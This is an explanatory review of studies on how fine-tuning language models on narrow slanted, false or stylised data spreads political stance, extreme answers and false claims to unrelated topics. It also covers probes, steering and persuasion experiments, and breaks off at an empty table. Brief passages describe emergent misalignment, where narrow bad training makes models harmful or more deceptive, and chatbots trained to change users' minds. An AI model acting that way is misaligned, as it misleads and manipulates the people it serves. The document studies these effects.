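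The style of the answers mattered as well as their content. When the researchers rewrote the right-leaning answers in ChatGPT's usual conversational tone, the average shift fell from 0.20 to 0.13. Training also changed how often the model chose "left" or "right" for physical directions. When it had to pick one of the two words in questions such as which way to turn at a fork, the base model chose "right" 44.5% of the time, the right-trained copy 49.0% and the left-trained copy 36.1%. Choices between east and west did not change. At least part of the spillover therefore seems to come from associations between words, since which way to turn is not a political question.

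Political stances also shifted when the training answers didn't mention policy. One pair of copies learned from 100 conversational answers about music. The right-coded answers preferred country music, praised "real instruments" and objected to filthy lyrics, while the left-coded ones preferred hip-hop and pop. The right-coded copy moved 0.31 to the right on the environment and 0.30 on criminal justice, about as far as the copy trained on right-leaning economics. This is better evidence for persona inference than the economics result, because liking country music doesn't commit anyone to a view on environmental regulation. A copy trained on 50 workplace answers written in the style of a diversity consultant moved about 90% as far left as the copy trained on left-leaning economics.

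### Does a prompt have the same effect?

Graham and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4.1 already made these associations before fine-tuning. They gave the original model a prompt with five of the training questions and answers and told it to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics. This method, called few-shot prompting, does not change the model's weights.

On new economics questions, putting examples in the prompt shifted the model almost as much as fine-tuning did. Right-leaning examples moved it by 0.22 and right-leaning training by 0.23, while left-leaning examples moved it by 0.22 and left-leaning training by 0.26. On the ten unrelated categories, left-leaning examples produced an average shift of 0.15, more than three-quarters of the shift from training. Right-leaning examples produced an average shift of only 0.01, compared with about 0.20 from training, and on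 criminal justice they moved the model 0.11 to the left.

The researchers recommend few-shot prompting as a low-compute way to preview which direction fine-tuning will push a model. Their figures support this for the left-leaning data. For the right-leaning data, few-shot prompting produced almost no spillover, but fine-tuning produced a lot. One possible reason is that GPT-4.1's earlier training makes it less likely to give right-wing answers on sensitive subjects, and five examples in a prompt are not enough to overcome that.

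### Smaller effects on other tests

The effect is much smaller on OpinionsQA, an established opinion survey of 1,506 multiple-choice questions from Pew's American panel. Graham and colleagues scored how closely each model's answers matched those of Democrats and of Republicans, with 1 a perfect match, and subtracted the Republican score from the Democratic one. The difference was +0.05 for the base model, +0.01 for the right-trained copy and +0.07 for the left-trained copy.

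These differences are in the expected direction and were measured without a judge model. But they are hard to interpret, because the score can't exceed the average distance between the two parties' own answers, and the paper doesn't report that distance. The shifts were concentrated in a few subjects. On a set of gun questions from 2020, the left-trained copy scored +0.21 and the right-trained copy −0.03, while on trust in science both stayed within 0.01 of zero. The right-trained copy's answers became more like Republicans' but no less like Democrats'.

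A replication on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, gave weaker support than the researchers' summary suggests. They call the result directionally consistent, with the right-trained copy moving 0.04 to the right and the left-trained copy 0.09 to the left. But the balanced copy moved 0.06 to the right, further than the right-trained one, so there is no sign on this test that right-leaning content had any effect beyond that of balanced economics content. When the model had to choose between a left-coded and a right-coded option, however, the right-trained copy picked the left-coded one 21% of the time, compared with 32% for the balanced copy, 39% for the base model and 46% for the left-trained copy.

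Mixing in ordinary data reduced the spillover. When the researchers added 200 generic questions and answers about programming, productivity and practical tasks to the 200 economics examples, the left-trained copy of GPT-4.1 kept about half its shift and still differed significantly from the base model in all ten categories. The right-trained copy's average shift fell to 0.02, and it differed significantly in only two categories. Since GPT-4.1 starts slightly to the left, the researchers suggest that dilution weakens training more when the training pushes against the model's existing lean. The effect of Chen and colleagues' right-leaning data on Llama persisted under far heavier dilution, but they used five times as many slanted answers.

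### Extreme answers

Some of the copies went beyond ordinary partisan views. Graham and colleagues asked eight open questions, such as "What do you think about immigrants?", covering ethnic groups, immigrants, transgender people, gay marriage and women in leadership. They sampled 20 answers to each and had GPT-4.1 mark which were extreme. The base model and the balanced copy gave no extreme answers. The right-trained economics copy gave them 28% of the time on average, and 70% of the time when asked about Jewish people. With only eight questions, the 95% confidence interval for the 28% average runs from 7% to 48%.

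The left-trained copy gave extreme answers 1% of the time, but these eight questions mostly invite prejudice against minorities and women, so they are a poor test for left-wing extremism. A separate set of 85 prompts covered subjects such as revolutionary violence and the denial of communist atrocities. On those prompts, the left-trained copy scored 0.37 for extremity on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.11 for the base model.

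The slant of the training data explains only part of the increase. The right-trained copy scored 0.31 on the left-wing prompts, almost as high as the left-trained copy. On a matching set of right-wing prompts, the balanced copy scored 0.28, the same as the right-trained copy and about three times the base model's 0.09. Many of these prompts push the model towards an extreme answer, and fine-tuning of any kind may have made it more likely to give one. The open questions don't push the model this way, and the balanced copy stayed at zero on them.

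### Arithmetic scores and false claims

Graham and colleagues tested 20 fine-tuned copies on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Nineteen scored within one point of the base model. The table shows scores for some of these copies, along with two other measures. The last column gives their average score for challenging users who described dangerous delusions or plans, such as skipping chemotherapy. A score of 1 means full pushback.

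| Training data | GSM8K | Extreme answers to open questions | Pushback on delusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 94.6% | 0% | 0.74 |
| Balanced economics | 94.8% | 0% | 0.74 |
| Left-leaning economics | 94.5% | 1% | 0.82 |
| Right-leaning economics | 94.1% | 28% | 0.82 |
| Left-coded music | 93.6% | 6% | 0.81 |
| Right-coded music | 95.5% | 51% | 0.69 |
| Accurate food safety | 94.2% | 0% | 0.82 |
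| Accurate food safety, wellness tone | 94.5% | 0% | 0.58 |
| False food safety | 78.4% | 69% | 0.10 |

Differences of a point or less could easily be due to chance. The results show that light political training (200 examples or fewer, repeated four times) does not necessarily damage simple calculation. The outcome might differ with larger datasets, such as Rozado's, or on harder problems.

Capability scores are also a very poor guide to factual accuracy. Graham and colleagues trained a copy of the model on conversational, right-leaning text about economics, then asked it about the work of Charles Murray, a political scientist known for his writing on intelligence. It answered that individual genetic differences account for about 70% to 80% of the gap between Black and White IQ scores. The copy stated this highly contested claim as fact, while the base model had been dismissive. The copy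 still scored 94.2% on GSM8K, within half a point of the base model.

In an even plainer example, the right-coded music copy generated the false claim, when asked about Jewish people, that they make up 40% of Congress. The real share is well under 10%. That figure can't have come from the copy's training data, which consisted of opinions about songs and artists. This copy also tied for the highest GSM8K score.

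The copy trained to take left-wing positions on economics also claimed that nonviolent movements often achieve only symbolic gains. This sweeping historical claim is weaker evidence of changed beliefs, because the prompt had asked for the best case for violent revolution.

The researchers selected all of these examples to show how extreme the answers could be. The examples show that a copy can make false or contested claims while its arithmetic stays intact, but not how often this happens. Measuring that would require testing the same copies on a balanced set of checkable claims from topics outside the training data, which nobody appears to have done.

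### Is false content worse than slant?

The three food-safety copies come closest to separating the effect of falsehood from that of tone. All three were trained on answers to the same 100 questions, and only the one trained on false claims dropped substantially on GSM8K, by 16.2 points. This difference does not by itself establish that false content damages general capability and slant does not.

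Other experiments make that conclusion doubtful. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues sorted wrong answers into five levels, from nearly right to nonsensical, and trained a separate copy of a Qwen model on each, along with control models trained on correct answers. Among the copies trained on wrong mathematics answers, the share of misaligned responses, such as harmful advice, to unrelated questions rose from 4% with the mildest errors to over 60% with the worst. General capability hardly changed. Some copies trained on trivia did slightly worse on MMLU, and some trained on cooking did worse at following instructions, but these losses did not grow as the training answers became more wrong.

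Models can also score much worse after fine-tuning on accurate content. *InstructReplay* (2026) describes three models fine-tuned on 9,600 short factual questions and answers from each of two domains. Their scores on tests that require written answers fell by 35 points on average, while their MMLU scores stayed within three points of where they started. On one reasoning test, the marking program could not extract an answer from 45% of replies, up from 6% before fine-tuning. The models had learned to reply in a sentence, which left no room to work through a problem.

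The form of the training answers may also have affected the false food-safety copy, although their length probably didn't, because they were about as long as the accurate ones. The answers encouraged distrust of measurement. One advises people to trust their senses over a thermometer, and a model that picks up this attitude might work through calculations less carefully. This is a guess, because Graham and colleagues don't break down the copy's mistakes. They also trained only one copy on false food-safety data, and an unlucky training run could have made the loss larger.

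False content therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for a loss of general capability. False content has a much clearer effect on what a model asserts. The researchers scored answers from 0 (scientifically rigorous) to 1 (credulous) and found that the copy of the model trained on false food-safety content moved by 0.86 on history and archaeology and 0.87 on weather lore, neither of which appeared in its fine-tuning data.

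Tone alone also had a considerable effect. The copy trained on accurate advice in a wellness tone moved by 0.35 on history and 0.42 on weather. Part of this may be the judge reacting to soothing language, since the copy's answers about hobbies and games also moved by 0.27. That is a weaker explanation for the copy's fall in pushback. When a user blamed a 5G mast for intrusive thoughts, the base model corrected the belief, while this copy sympathised. Fact-checking the training data would not have prevented this, because the advice in it was already accurate.

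Political slant had a different result. Both the left-trained and right-trained economics copies pushed back against delusions more than the base model did. The right-trained copy accepted claims about race when they were phrased in academic language but resisted conspiracy theories, roughly as one would expect from a persona based on dry economics papers. Which errors spread probably depends on whom the training answers sound like, so a partisan dataset written in the style of talk radio could produce different ones.

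### Sports teams and a failed prediction

If models infer a whole persona from a few preferences, training them to favor certain sports teams might change their politics. Terry tested this by fine-tuning two copies of Qwen2.5 32B on a single question, "What's your favorite sports team?" One copy saw 98 answers naming teams from coastal states, and the other saw 99 naming teams from the American South. Terry asked each model to rate its support from 0 to 9 on nine political questions chosen in advance, including ones about abortion, immigration and the two main parties.

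The base model put over 95% of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions. Both fine-tuned copies spread their probability more widely, and on some questions the centre of the distribution moved by several points. They often gave the immigration enforcement agency ICE a 0, where the base model gave it a 5, and occasionally rated gay marriage at 1 instead of 9. Terry predicted that the two copies would move in opposite political directions, but they mostly moved in the same direction. Both became more supportive of gun rights, usually a conservative position, and of abortion rights, usually a liberal one.

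Many of these answers don't look like settled opinions. When Terry asked the copies to explain their most unusual ratings, they sometimes defended the ratings, but they also produced irrelevant text, contradicted themselves or said they had meant another number. One copy, explaining its rating of 1 out of 9 on gay marriage, called marriage equality a basic human right. Terry suggests that the copies may have lost some coherence or learned to voice opinions where the base model would deny having any.

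The training data may have encouraged the spread directly. It paired one question with about a hundred different answers, so training rewarded dividing probability among many options, and the copies may have done the same with the ratings. A third copy trained on favourite colours or pizza toppings would have helped test this.

The sports result limits the persona explanation but doesn't refute it. A list of team names is a much weaker clue to political views than an answer that praises country music and complains about filthy lyrics, since plenty of liberals support Southern teams. Terry's experiment does show that a change in political answers after narrow training need not reflect a coherent ideology, and that plausible stereotypes are a poor guide to the direction of the change.

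### Judges, categories and newer models

The two studies that found clear spillover relied heavily on judge models. In Chen and colleagues' study, GPT-4 both wrote the training answers and labelled the results, although its labels agreed fairly well with those of three human annotators (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.70 to 0.73). In Graham and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1 was both the base model and the judge. Subtracting the base model's score would cancel out a constant bias, but if the judge detects right-wing language more readily than left-wing language, the comparison between sides would still be distorted. Graham and colleagues also ran a forced-choice test that needs no judge, and its results give good reason to think that the overall pattern is real. Copies of GPT-4.1 trained on right-leaning, balanced and left-leaning economics chose the left-coded option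 23%, 60% and 84% of the time, respectively.

The choice of categories is a more serious limit on claims about breadth. Graham and colleagues picked the ten categories by hand and acknowledge that they can't detect shifts in areas they didn't think to test. The categories also aren't independent. American views on criminal justice, the environment and education tend to go together, so a single move along the left–right axis would show up in all of them. The results establish that the axis is broad, but not how many separate beliefs changed.

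It is also uncertain whether current models would behave the same way. Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 are much less capable than today's best models, and none of the experiments used a model that reasons at length before answering. The nearest evidence on newer models comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, leads to harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 such datasets, most of which contained incorrect advice and one of which covered political opinions. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on good answers to the same questions, which showed almost no increase in misaligned behaviour.

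The effects varied widely between models. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 the worst possible behaviour, the average increase was 0.57 for Ministral 3 14B but only 0.08 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B, the two most recent models. Gemma 4 still became noticeably more deceptive despite its low average. Qwen3.8 may have changed so little because the LoRA add-on left much of its unusual architecture untouched.

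General capability, averaged over tests of science, arithmetic and following instructions, fell by more than five points in only two of the eight models. Of the other six, one lost 1.7 points and five gained slightly. The share of coherent answers fell in all eight, by as much as 27 percentage points in Qwen3 8B, whose average capability score rose slightly. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset only once. They also averaged these figures over all 13 datasets, so the results don't show how the newer models responded to the political data alone.

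## Where political stance sits inside a model

A model could have a separate stance on each issue, or its answers on many issues could depend on one shared internal quantity. If they depend on a shared quantity, training that shifts it through answers about taxes will also shift answers about crime. If that quantity is also separate from the model's factual knowledge, a trainer could change the model's politics without damaging that knowledge.

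Suppose a model's lean on each topic is the sum of a shared part and a topic-specific part, and training moves its lean on crime one point to the right (the numbers here are invented). If 0.7 of that point comes from the shared part, the model's lean on every other topic also moves right by 0.7. If the shared part can't change, the whole point has to come from the crime-specific part, and the model's lean on other topics doesn't change.

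Researchers look for such quantities in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Activations change with every word, unlike the weights, which stay the same from one question to the next. A model computes its activations in a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one before.

### Neurons that differ on every topic

In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues traced spillover to individual neurons in two Llama and two Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each neuron is a small unit within a layer and produces one activation per token.

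They used IdeoINST, Chen and colleagues' dataset, to train a left-wing and a right-wing copy of each model on each of its six topics. They then ran the same questions and answers through both copies and scored every neuron by how much its activation differed:

score = √( Σ (a_right − a_left)² / number of answer tokens )

If a neuron's activations differ by 0.4 on one token and 0.2 on the next, its score over those two tokens is √(0.20 / 2), or about 0.32. For each topic, the researchers kept roughly the 5% of neurons with the highest scores. They called a neuron "general" if they kept it for all six topics, and "topic-specific" if they kept it for only some. General neurons made up about 4.35% of the total and topic-specific ones about 0.65%.

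About 87% of the neurons selected for any one topic were also selected for the other five. Six random selections of 5% of neurons would have almost none in common. But the overlap alone doesn't show that these neurons deal with politics. The score uses raw differences, so neurons with large activations might rank highly after any kind of fine-tuning. Comparing two copies trained on different non-political writing styles would test this, but the researchers don't report such a comparison.

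Their causal test is more convincing. While the base model was writing an answer, they replaced the activations of selected neurons with those from a right-wing copy. Replacing the general neurons' activations moved answers to the right across topics, while replacing those of topic-specific neurons mainly moved answers on their own topics. The general group is almost seven times larger, which may account for some of its broader effect but can't explain why the small groups mostly affected their own topics. The researchers only tried pushing the models to the right, and nearly all the models' starting scores were on the left.

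### Freezing the general neurons

If the general neurons cause spillover, stopping them from changing should limit it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested this with a method called InhibitFT, which blocks updates to those neurons' weights and trains the rest of the model as usual. They measured spillover as the typical size of the shift on the five topics absent from training:

R = √( Σ (lean after − lean before)² / 5 )

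Lean runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer left or right, with no neutral option, so a mildly slanted answer counted as much as an extreme one. The table shows R for Llama 3.1 8B after training on right-leaning answers.

| Topic trained | Ordinary fine-tuning | General neurons frozen | Random neurons frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.847 | 0.433 | 0.907 |
| Race | 0.517 | 0.278 | 0.717 |
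| Economy | 0.682 | 0.439 | 0.717 |
| Immigration | 0.679 | 0.479 | 0.691 |
| Gender | 0.499 | 0.396 | 0.514 |
| Science | 0.547 | 0.505 | 0.577 |

Freezing the general neurons cut spillover from crime training by 49%, but spillover from science training by only 8%. The base model scored −0.78 on the economy. A shift of 0.847 would move that score to +0.07, just right of centre, while a shift 49% smaller, 0.433, would leave it at −0.35.

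Freezing random neurons never helped, so the choice of neurons matters. But on race, it raised spillover by 0.2 compared with ordinary fine-tuning, for no obvious reason. If results vary that much between training runs, the 0.04 improvement on science could easily be due to chance.

The researchers report that the method reduced spillover by about 20% on average across the four models. Their tables suggest that this figure is actually an average fall of about 0.2 in R, although R fell by 0.15 for Llama 3.2 3B, which doesn't match the reported 20.3%. As a share of the original, spillover fell by between 33% and 40% in each model, so the method worked better than the reported 20% implies, but most of the spillover remained.

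Freezing more neurons eventually made the results worse. With a cut-off of 25% instead of 5%, spillover from crime training rose from 0.433 to 0.703. The researchers attribute this to the looser cut-off separating general from topic-specific neurons less precisely. But every neuron frozen at 5% was also frozen at 25%, so training must have reached similar answers through weights that were still free to change. The general neurons are probably only one of several routes for spillover.

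The paper also states that the method preserves the models' "utility", which it measures by automatically scoring whether answers are grammatically acceptable and relevant to the question. Both scores changed little. An answer with an invented crime rate could score well on both, so the experiment doesn't show whether freezing these neurons also prevents factual errors from spreading.

### One political direction or several

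Other researchers look for patterns across many activations instead of single neurons. They often use a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

lean = w · h

Here h is the list of activations and w is the list of weights that best predicts political lean. These weights define a direction among all the possible combinations of activations. Researchers can then test whether the direction affects the output by adding a multiple of it while the model writes, which they call steering:

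h′ = h + αw

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes on three chat models with 7 billion parameters each. They asked each model to write a statement by each of 552 American politicians, and used its activations to predict how liberal or conservative that person's voting record was. For politicians left out of training, the best probes' rankings had a correlation of about 0.85 with rankings based on voting records. Non-linear probes did no better overall.

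The same probes predicted the slant of 400 news outlets, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.80, so they hadn't simply memorised the politicians' scores. Steering along the probes' directions shifted the models' writing on all nine issues tested. It worked best on immigration and abortion, and less well on free speech and trust in science. Since the same set of directions shifted writing on all nine issues, fine-tuning on one issue could plausibly shift answers on the other eight by changing the same activations.

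Finding a single left–right axis with a probe doesn't prove that a model has only one political axis. American politicians' views on different issues tend to go together, so a probe trained on their voting records would find a single axis even if the model also represented the issues separately.

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, looked for separate directions on economic, diplomatic, civil and social questions in eight models. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. If the model used a single left–right axis, the directions for economic equality (left) and state authority (right) should be close to opposite. Their similarity was 0.85 in an early layer of Llama 3 8B, where the model barely distinguished them, and −0.17 in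 a late layer, where they were nearly unrelated. The separate directions also classified statements from unfamiliar questionnaires better than a single left–right direction did.

Models may represent ideology differently across political tasks as well as topics. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Tianyi Zhang (2025) found that steering along ideological directions carried over well to detecting political bias but less well to simulating how people vote. Zhang concludes that models represent ideology in several partly separate structures.

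These studies suggest that stances on different issues share some, but not all, of their internal representation. That would explain why spillover is common but uneven, and why freezing the general neurons removed only part of it.

The studies disagree about which layers carry political stance most strongly. Kim and colleagues found the most predictive activations mainly in the middle layers, and *Steering Towards Fairness* (2025) also reports the strongest ideological signals there. Zhang, Yang and colleagues found most of their political neurons in the topmost layers. Both findings could be right, because small differences between two fine-tuned copies may grow from layer to layer. The neurons nearest the output would then differ most, even if the political judgment formed earlier.

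### What training for neutrality leaves in place

Developers usually train assistants to give balanced answers on political subjects. Tam studied one such assistant, the Instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B, in two papers. In the first, *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026), Tam trained probes on the assistant's activations as it processed 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. At layer 18 of 32, the probe scored a randomly chosen Republican tweet higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one about 94% of the time. When Tam asked the assistant which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right 64% of the time. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that the assistant's activations contain more political information than its answers show.

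Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, then gave 84 prompts to the assistant and to the version that had only been pretrained. The pretrained version often took sides. For example, it continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", while the assistant described the policy neutrally. The pretrained version's scores along the layer-18 direction ranged from −0.50 to 1.25, and the assistant's from −0.01 to 0.39.

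Tam also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into simpler patterns called features. Five of these features matched recognisable political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden or support for progressive legislation. A few prompts activated some of the five in the pretrained version, but no prompt activated any of them in the assistant. When Tam artificially added the anti-Biden feature, the pretrained version called diversity programmes in the federal government "a joke", while the assistant still gave a neutral description.

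Tam concludes that training an assistant for neutrality left its partisan structure in place but cut that structure's connection to the output. The training probably only weakened the connection, because in *The Amplifying Mirror*, pushing the same assistant along the whole partisan direction changed its answers and sometimes reversed its position on a policy.

Tam's evidence is limited to one model. Tam also trained the probe only on the assistant, so the pretrained version's scores may not measure partisanship in the same way. Tam notes that steering moved the partisan score equally in both versions, but adding a fixed vector changes the score by a fixed amount in any model, so this result is not evidence that the structure survived. The better evidence is that a probe could still separate the parties' tweets in the assistant and that steering along the probe's direction still worked.

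If other assistants are similar, a balanced answer doesn't show that a model lacks partisan associations, and a later trainer may be able to bring them back with little training. This could help explain why Graham and colleagues needed only 50 to 200 examples to shift GPT-4.1, although nobody has made the same internal measurements on that model. It also makes it more plausible that a trainer can add a slant without overwriting facts, because the model already has many of the associations involved.

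### Political stance and truth in the same model

Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, come closest to measuring how political stance affects a model's internal representation of truth. They trained probes on models with no assigned persona to separate true from false statements about uncontroversial subjects, such as whether *2001: A Space Odyssey* is a science fiction film or a romantic comedy. They then told the models to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican and applied the same probes.

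In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes correctly classified 94% to 99% of ordinary statements as true or false when the model had no persona. Accuracy stayed high with either persona, except that one of the three probes fell from 97% to 88% with the conservative persona. The model's internal representations therefore still mostly separated ordinary true statements from false ones when it had a political persona.

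The results were different for contested claims, which the researchers tested with 360 statements on 12 subjects, including climate change, the COVID-19 pandemic and election fraud. For statements that liberals were expected to endorse, the median probability of "true" on one probe was 86% with no persona and 98% with the liberal one. With the conservative persona, it fell well below 50% on all three probes. Statements expected to appeal to conservatives scored higher with the conservative persona than with the liberal one, but the probes still classified many of them as untrue. The researchers repeated the tests on seven other models of up to 70 billion parameters and found broadly similar shifts.

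These results fit the persona explanation. They also match Korver and colleagues' finding that right-wing role-play lowered accuracy on sensitive questions, since a persona seems to affect contested claims much more than general knowledge. But they don't show that either persona made the model less accurate, because the researchers grouped the contested statements by which side was expected to endorse them, not by whether they were true. A persona could move a probe's reading towards the truth on one statement and away from it on another.

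The readings are also hard to interpret, because a probe might detect what the current persona would assert rather than what the model has stored as fact. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) notes that whether models have genuine representations of truth at all is still an open question. The experiment also used prompts instead of fine-tuning. There is some reason to expect similar results from training, because the personas changed relationships between concepts much as training did in small word models trained on liberal or conservative text (an average correlation of 0.64 across the eight models).

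Steering experiments show more directly how a slant can produce false statements. When Tam pushed Llama to the right at the lowest strength tested, it completed "Medicare for All would" with a quotation attributed to a real Republican congressman, predicting a tax increase of 20% to 30%. When pushed to the left on expanding the Supreme Court, it produced a quotation attributed to Barack Obama, calling the idea a "grave threat" to democracy. Tam could find no source for either quotation. Tam argues that these are not ordinary random errors, because the model tended to name real people from the side it was being pushed towards.

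Partisan steering may not be the only cause, however. When Tam removed the partisan direction instead of strengthening it, the model still invented a newspaper byline. Tam also doesn't report how often the unmodified model made things up on the same 150 prompts. Without that figure, we can't tell how many of the inventions came from the slant rather than from interfering with the model or asking it to complete open-ended sentences.

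Steering doesn't necessarily reduce general knowledge. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models steered along directions for moral values kept their capability when tested on 2,000 MMLU questions. Moral values are related to political ones, but MMLU contains few facts that political camps dispute, so this result is consistent with a persona that distorts contested claims and leaves textbook knowledge intact. *IDEEA* (2026) tests a single steering method on TruthfulQA and, separately, on pairs of left-wing and right-wing statements. To connect the two, researchers would have to steer a model politically and then test its truthfulness.

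No published study appears to have tracked political and truth-related directions in the same model before and after ideological fine-tuning. Researchers could do this with the four-version design, using a balanced set of contested claims with known answers. They could also repeat Zhang, Yang and colleagues' freezing experiment and count factual errors on the untrained topics. If freezing the general neurons reduced the spread of political stance and the number of new errors, the two would probably share a cause. If the stance stopped spreading but the errors remained, the errors would need another explanation, such as ordinary forgetting.

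## Training for truth and training for persuasion

Researchers can also study the link between politics and accuracy without giving a model a political slant. They can train it to prefer true statements and then measure its politics, or train it to change people's minds and then count its false claims.

### Reward models trained on facts

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues trained reward models to score true statements above false ones, then checked which political statements scored higher. The scores show the models' political lean directly, so the researchers didn't need a judge to interpret free text.

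For the political test, they had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of statements, which they call TwinViews-13k. Each pair has a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, similar in style and length. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is that investing in clean energy will create jobs, and the right-leaning one is that subsidies for it distort the market and waste taxpayers' money. Other pairs, such as one on whether abortion should be legal, are mostly about values. A reward model leans left on this test if it gives the left-leaning statements a higher average score.

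The training data came from four sources: TruthfulQA, SciQ (science questions), FEVER (claims based on Wikipedia), and about 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods written by GPT-4 and Gemini. Each example paired a true statement with a false one. The researchers trained reward models from three sizes of Pythia, an open model, ranging from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, the reward model scored the left-leaning statements higher, and larger models usually leaned further left.

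Three ready-made reward models, trained on people's general preferences between answers, also leaned left. The largest leaned furthest left, but the models also differed in training data and method.

The lean appeared even though the researchers removed the political content they found in the datasets before training. Using a keyword search and manual check, they found such content in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other datasets.

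They also tested whether the models had learned superficial cues. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used "not" more often, for example, a model could penalise the word without learning anything about truth. They therefore trained a much simpler model that only counts words and phrases of up to three words. On the machine-written facts, its political lean resembled that of the Pythia models, so style is a likely explanation there. On the other three datasets, its results had no clear relationship to those of the Pythia models.

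The next table shows the gap in scores between right-leaning and left-leaning statements on nine of the paper's 15 topics. The paper gives one overall gap and an adjustment for each topic, and each number in the table is their sum. Negative numbers mean the left-leaning statements scored higher. Scores for the two groups of models are on different scales, so the sizes of the gaps are comparable only within a column.

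| Topic | Models trained on facts | Ready-made models |
|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.23 | −0.67 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.12 | −0.54 |
| Renewable energy | −0.11 | −0.86 |
| Immigration | −0.10 | −0.35 |
| Climate change | −0.07 | −1.37 |
| Minimum wage | −0.01 | −0.60 |
| Healthcare | +0.02 | −0.54 |
| Taxation | +0.03 | +0.13 |
| Death penalty | +0.15 | −0.48 |

The models trained on facts preferred the right-leaning side on five of the 15 topics, although the gap was large only on the death penalty. "Left-leaning" therefore describes an average over topics that depends on which ones are included.

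### Why training on facts might move a model left

The datasets may be slanted in ways that a search for political keywords would miss. For instance, they might contain more falsehoods that are popular on the right. If so, training on a dataset built around falsehoods popular on the left should move models the other way. A hidden slant is more plausible in TruthfulQA, which asks about conspiracies and stereotypes, than in a set of science questions.

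Style could still matter, because a three-word phrase can't capture tone or hedging. GPT-3.5 may also have been better at writing typical left-leaning statements than right-leaning ones. When the researchers had a small Gemma model label the statements, it gave the correct label an average probability of 81% for left-leaning statements and 65% for right-leaning ones, though Gemma may have been worse at recognising conservative views. If style is the cause, the gap should shrink when committed supporters of each side write the statements.

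A third explanation is that established facts support one camp's positions on some issues, so a model that learns to prefer truth will prefer those positions. This predicts large gaps where a statement depends on established facts and no gap where it only expresses values. The results by topic don't fit this prediction well. Scientists agree much more about the causes of climate change than economists do about the effects of unions, but the gap on unions was more than three times as large. The clearest preference for the right was on the death penalty, which is largely a moral question. Sorting the pairs into factual claims and value judgments would be a better test.

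The lean may also have been in the Pythia models before Fulay and colleagues trained them. If so, training on the same pairs with the "true" and "false" labels shuffled should produce a similar lean. Reward models built on different base models should also still differ in their values after identical training.

There is good evidence for that last prediction, though the evidence is not about left and right. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten reward models score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Models built on Llama favoured words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", more than models built on Gemma, which favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The difference remained when the researchers trained Llama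 and Gemma on the same preferences with the same settings, and they traced it to the pretrained versions.

Christian and colleagues also compared the language models directly and found that the gap between "freedom" and "love" generally grew with model size. The political lean in the Pythia models grew in a similar way. But Fulay and colleagues cite earlier work in which models with only pretraining tended to lean right, so Pythia may not have started on the left.

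No published study seems to have repeated the experiment with recent models. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reviews many studies that found a left lean in most leading models, and some that found right-leaning stances on particular topics. These studies can't show that truthfulness training caused the lean, because they tested finished assistants, which developers also train to be helpful and harmless.

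If training for truth pushes models left, training a model to be right-wing might counteract some of its truthfulness training. That could help explain why Korver and colleagues' right-wing models did worse on sensitive TruthfulQA questions. This link is speculative because Fulay and colleagues measured which statements small reward models scored higher, not what a chatbot would write.

### Training chatbots to change people's minds

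The evidence on persuasion is much more direct. In July 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, reported three experiments in which 19 language models tried to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. (*Science* published a later version that December.)

Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for two to ten turns, and rated it again. The model argued for a position the researchers had chosen from a politically balanced set. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings.

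The researchers then had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations. It scored 81% of them above 50 out of 100, which counted as accurate. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers. All of those messages came from one version of GPT-4o, so the ratings may be less reliable for claims from other models.

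Hackenburg and colleagues tried two training methods to make models more persuasive. One was supervised fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. The other used a reward model, which they made by training GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a person's opinion would change. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw the one the reward model scored highest.

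This second method only selects from replies the chatbot could already have written. It doesn't change the chatbot's weights, so forgetting can't explain any loss of accuracy.

According to the paper's abstract, training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51% and prompting by as much as 27%. The 51% figure probably refers to a small Llama model, whose effect rose from about 6 points to 9 with the reward model. The most persuasive prompt told models to concentrate on facts and evidence. Its average effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the researchers only told models to be as persuasive as possible.

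| Change | Effect on persuasion | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
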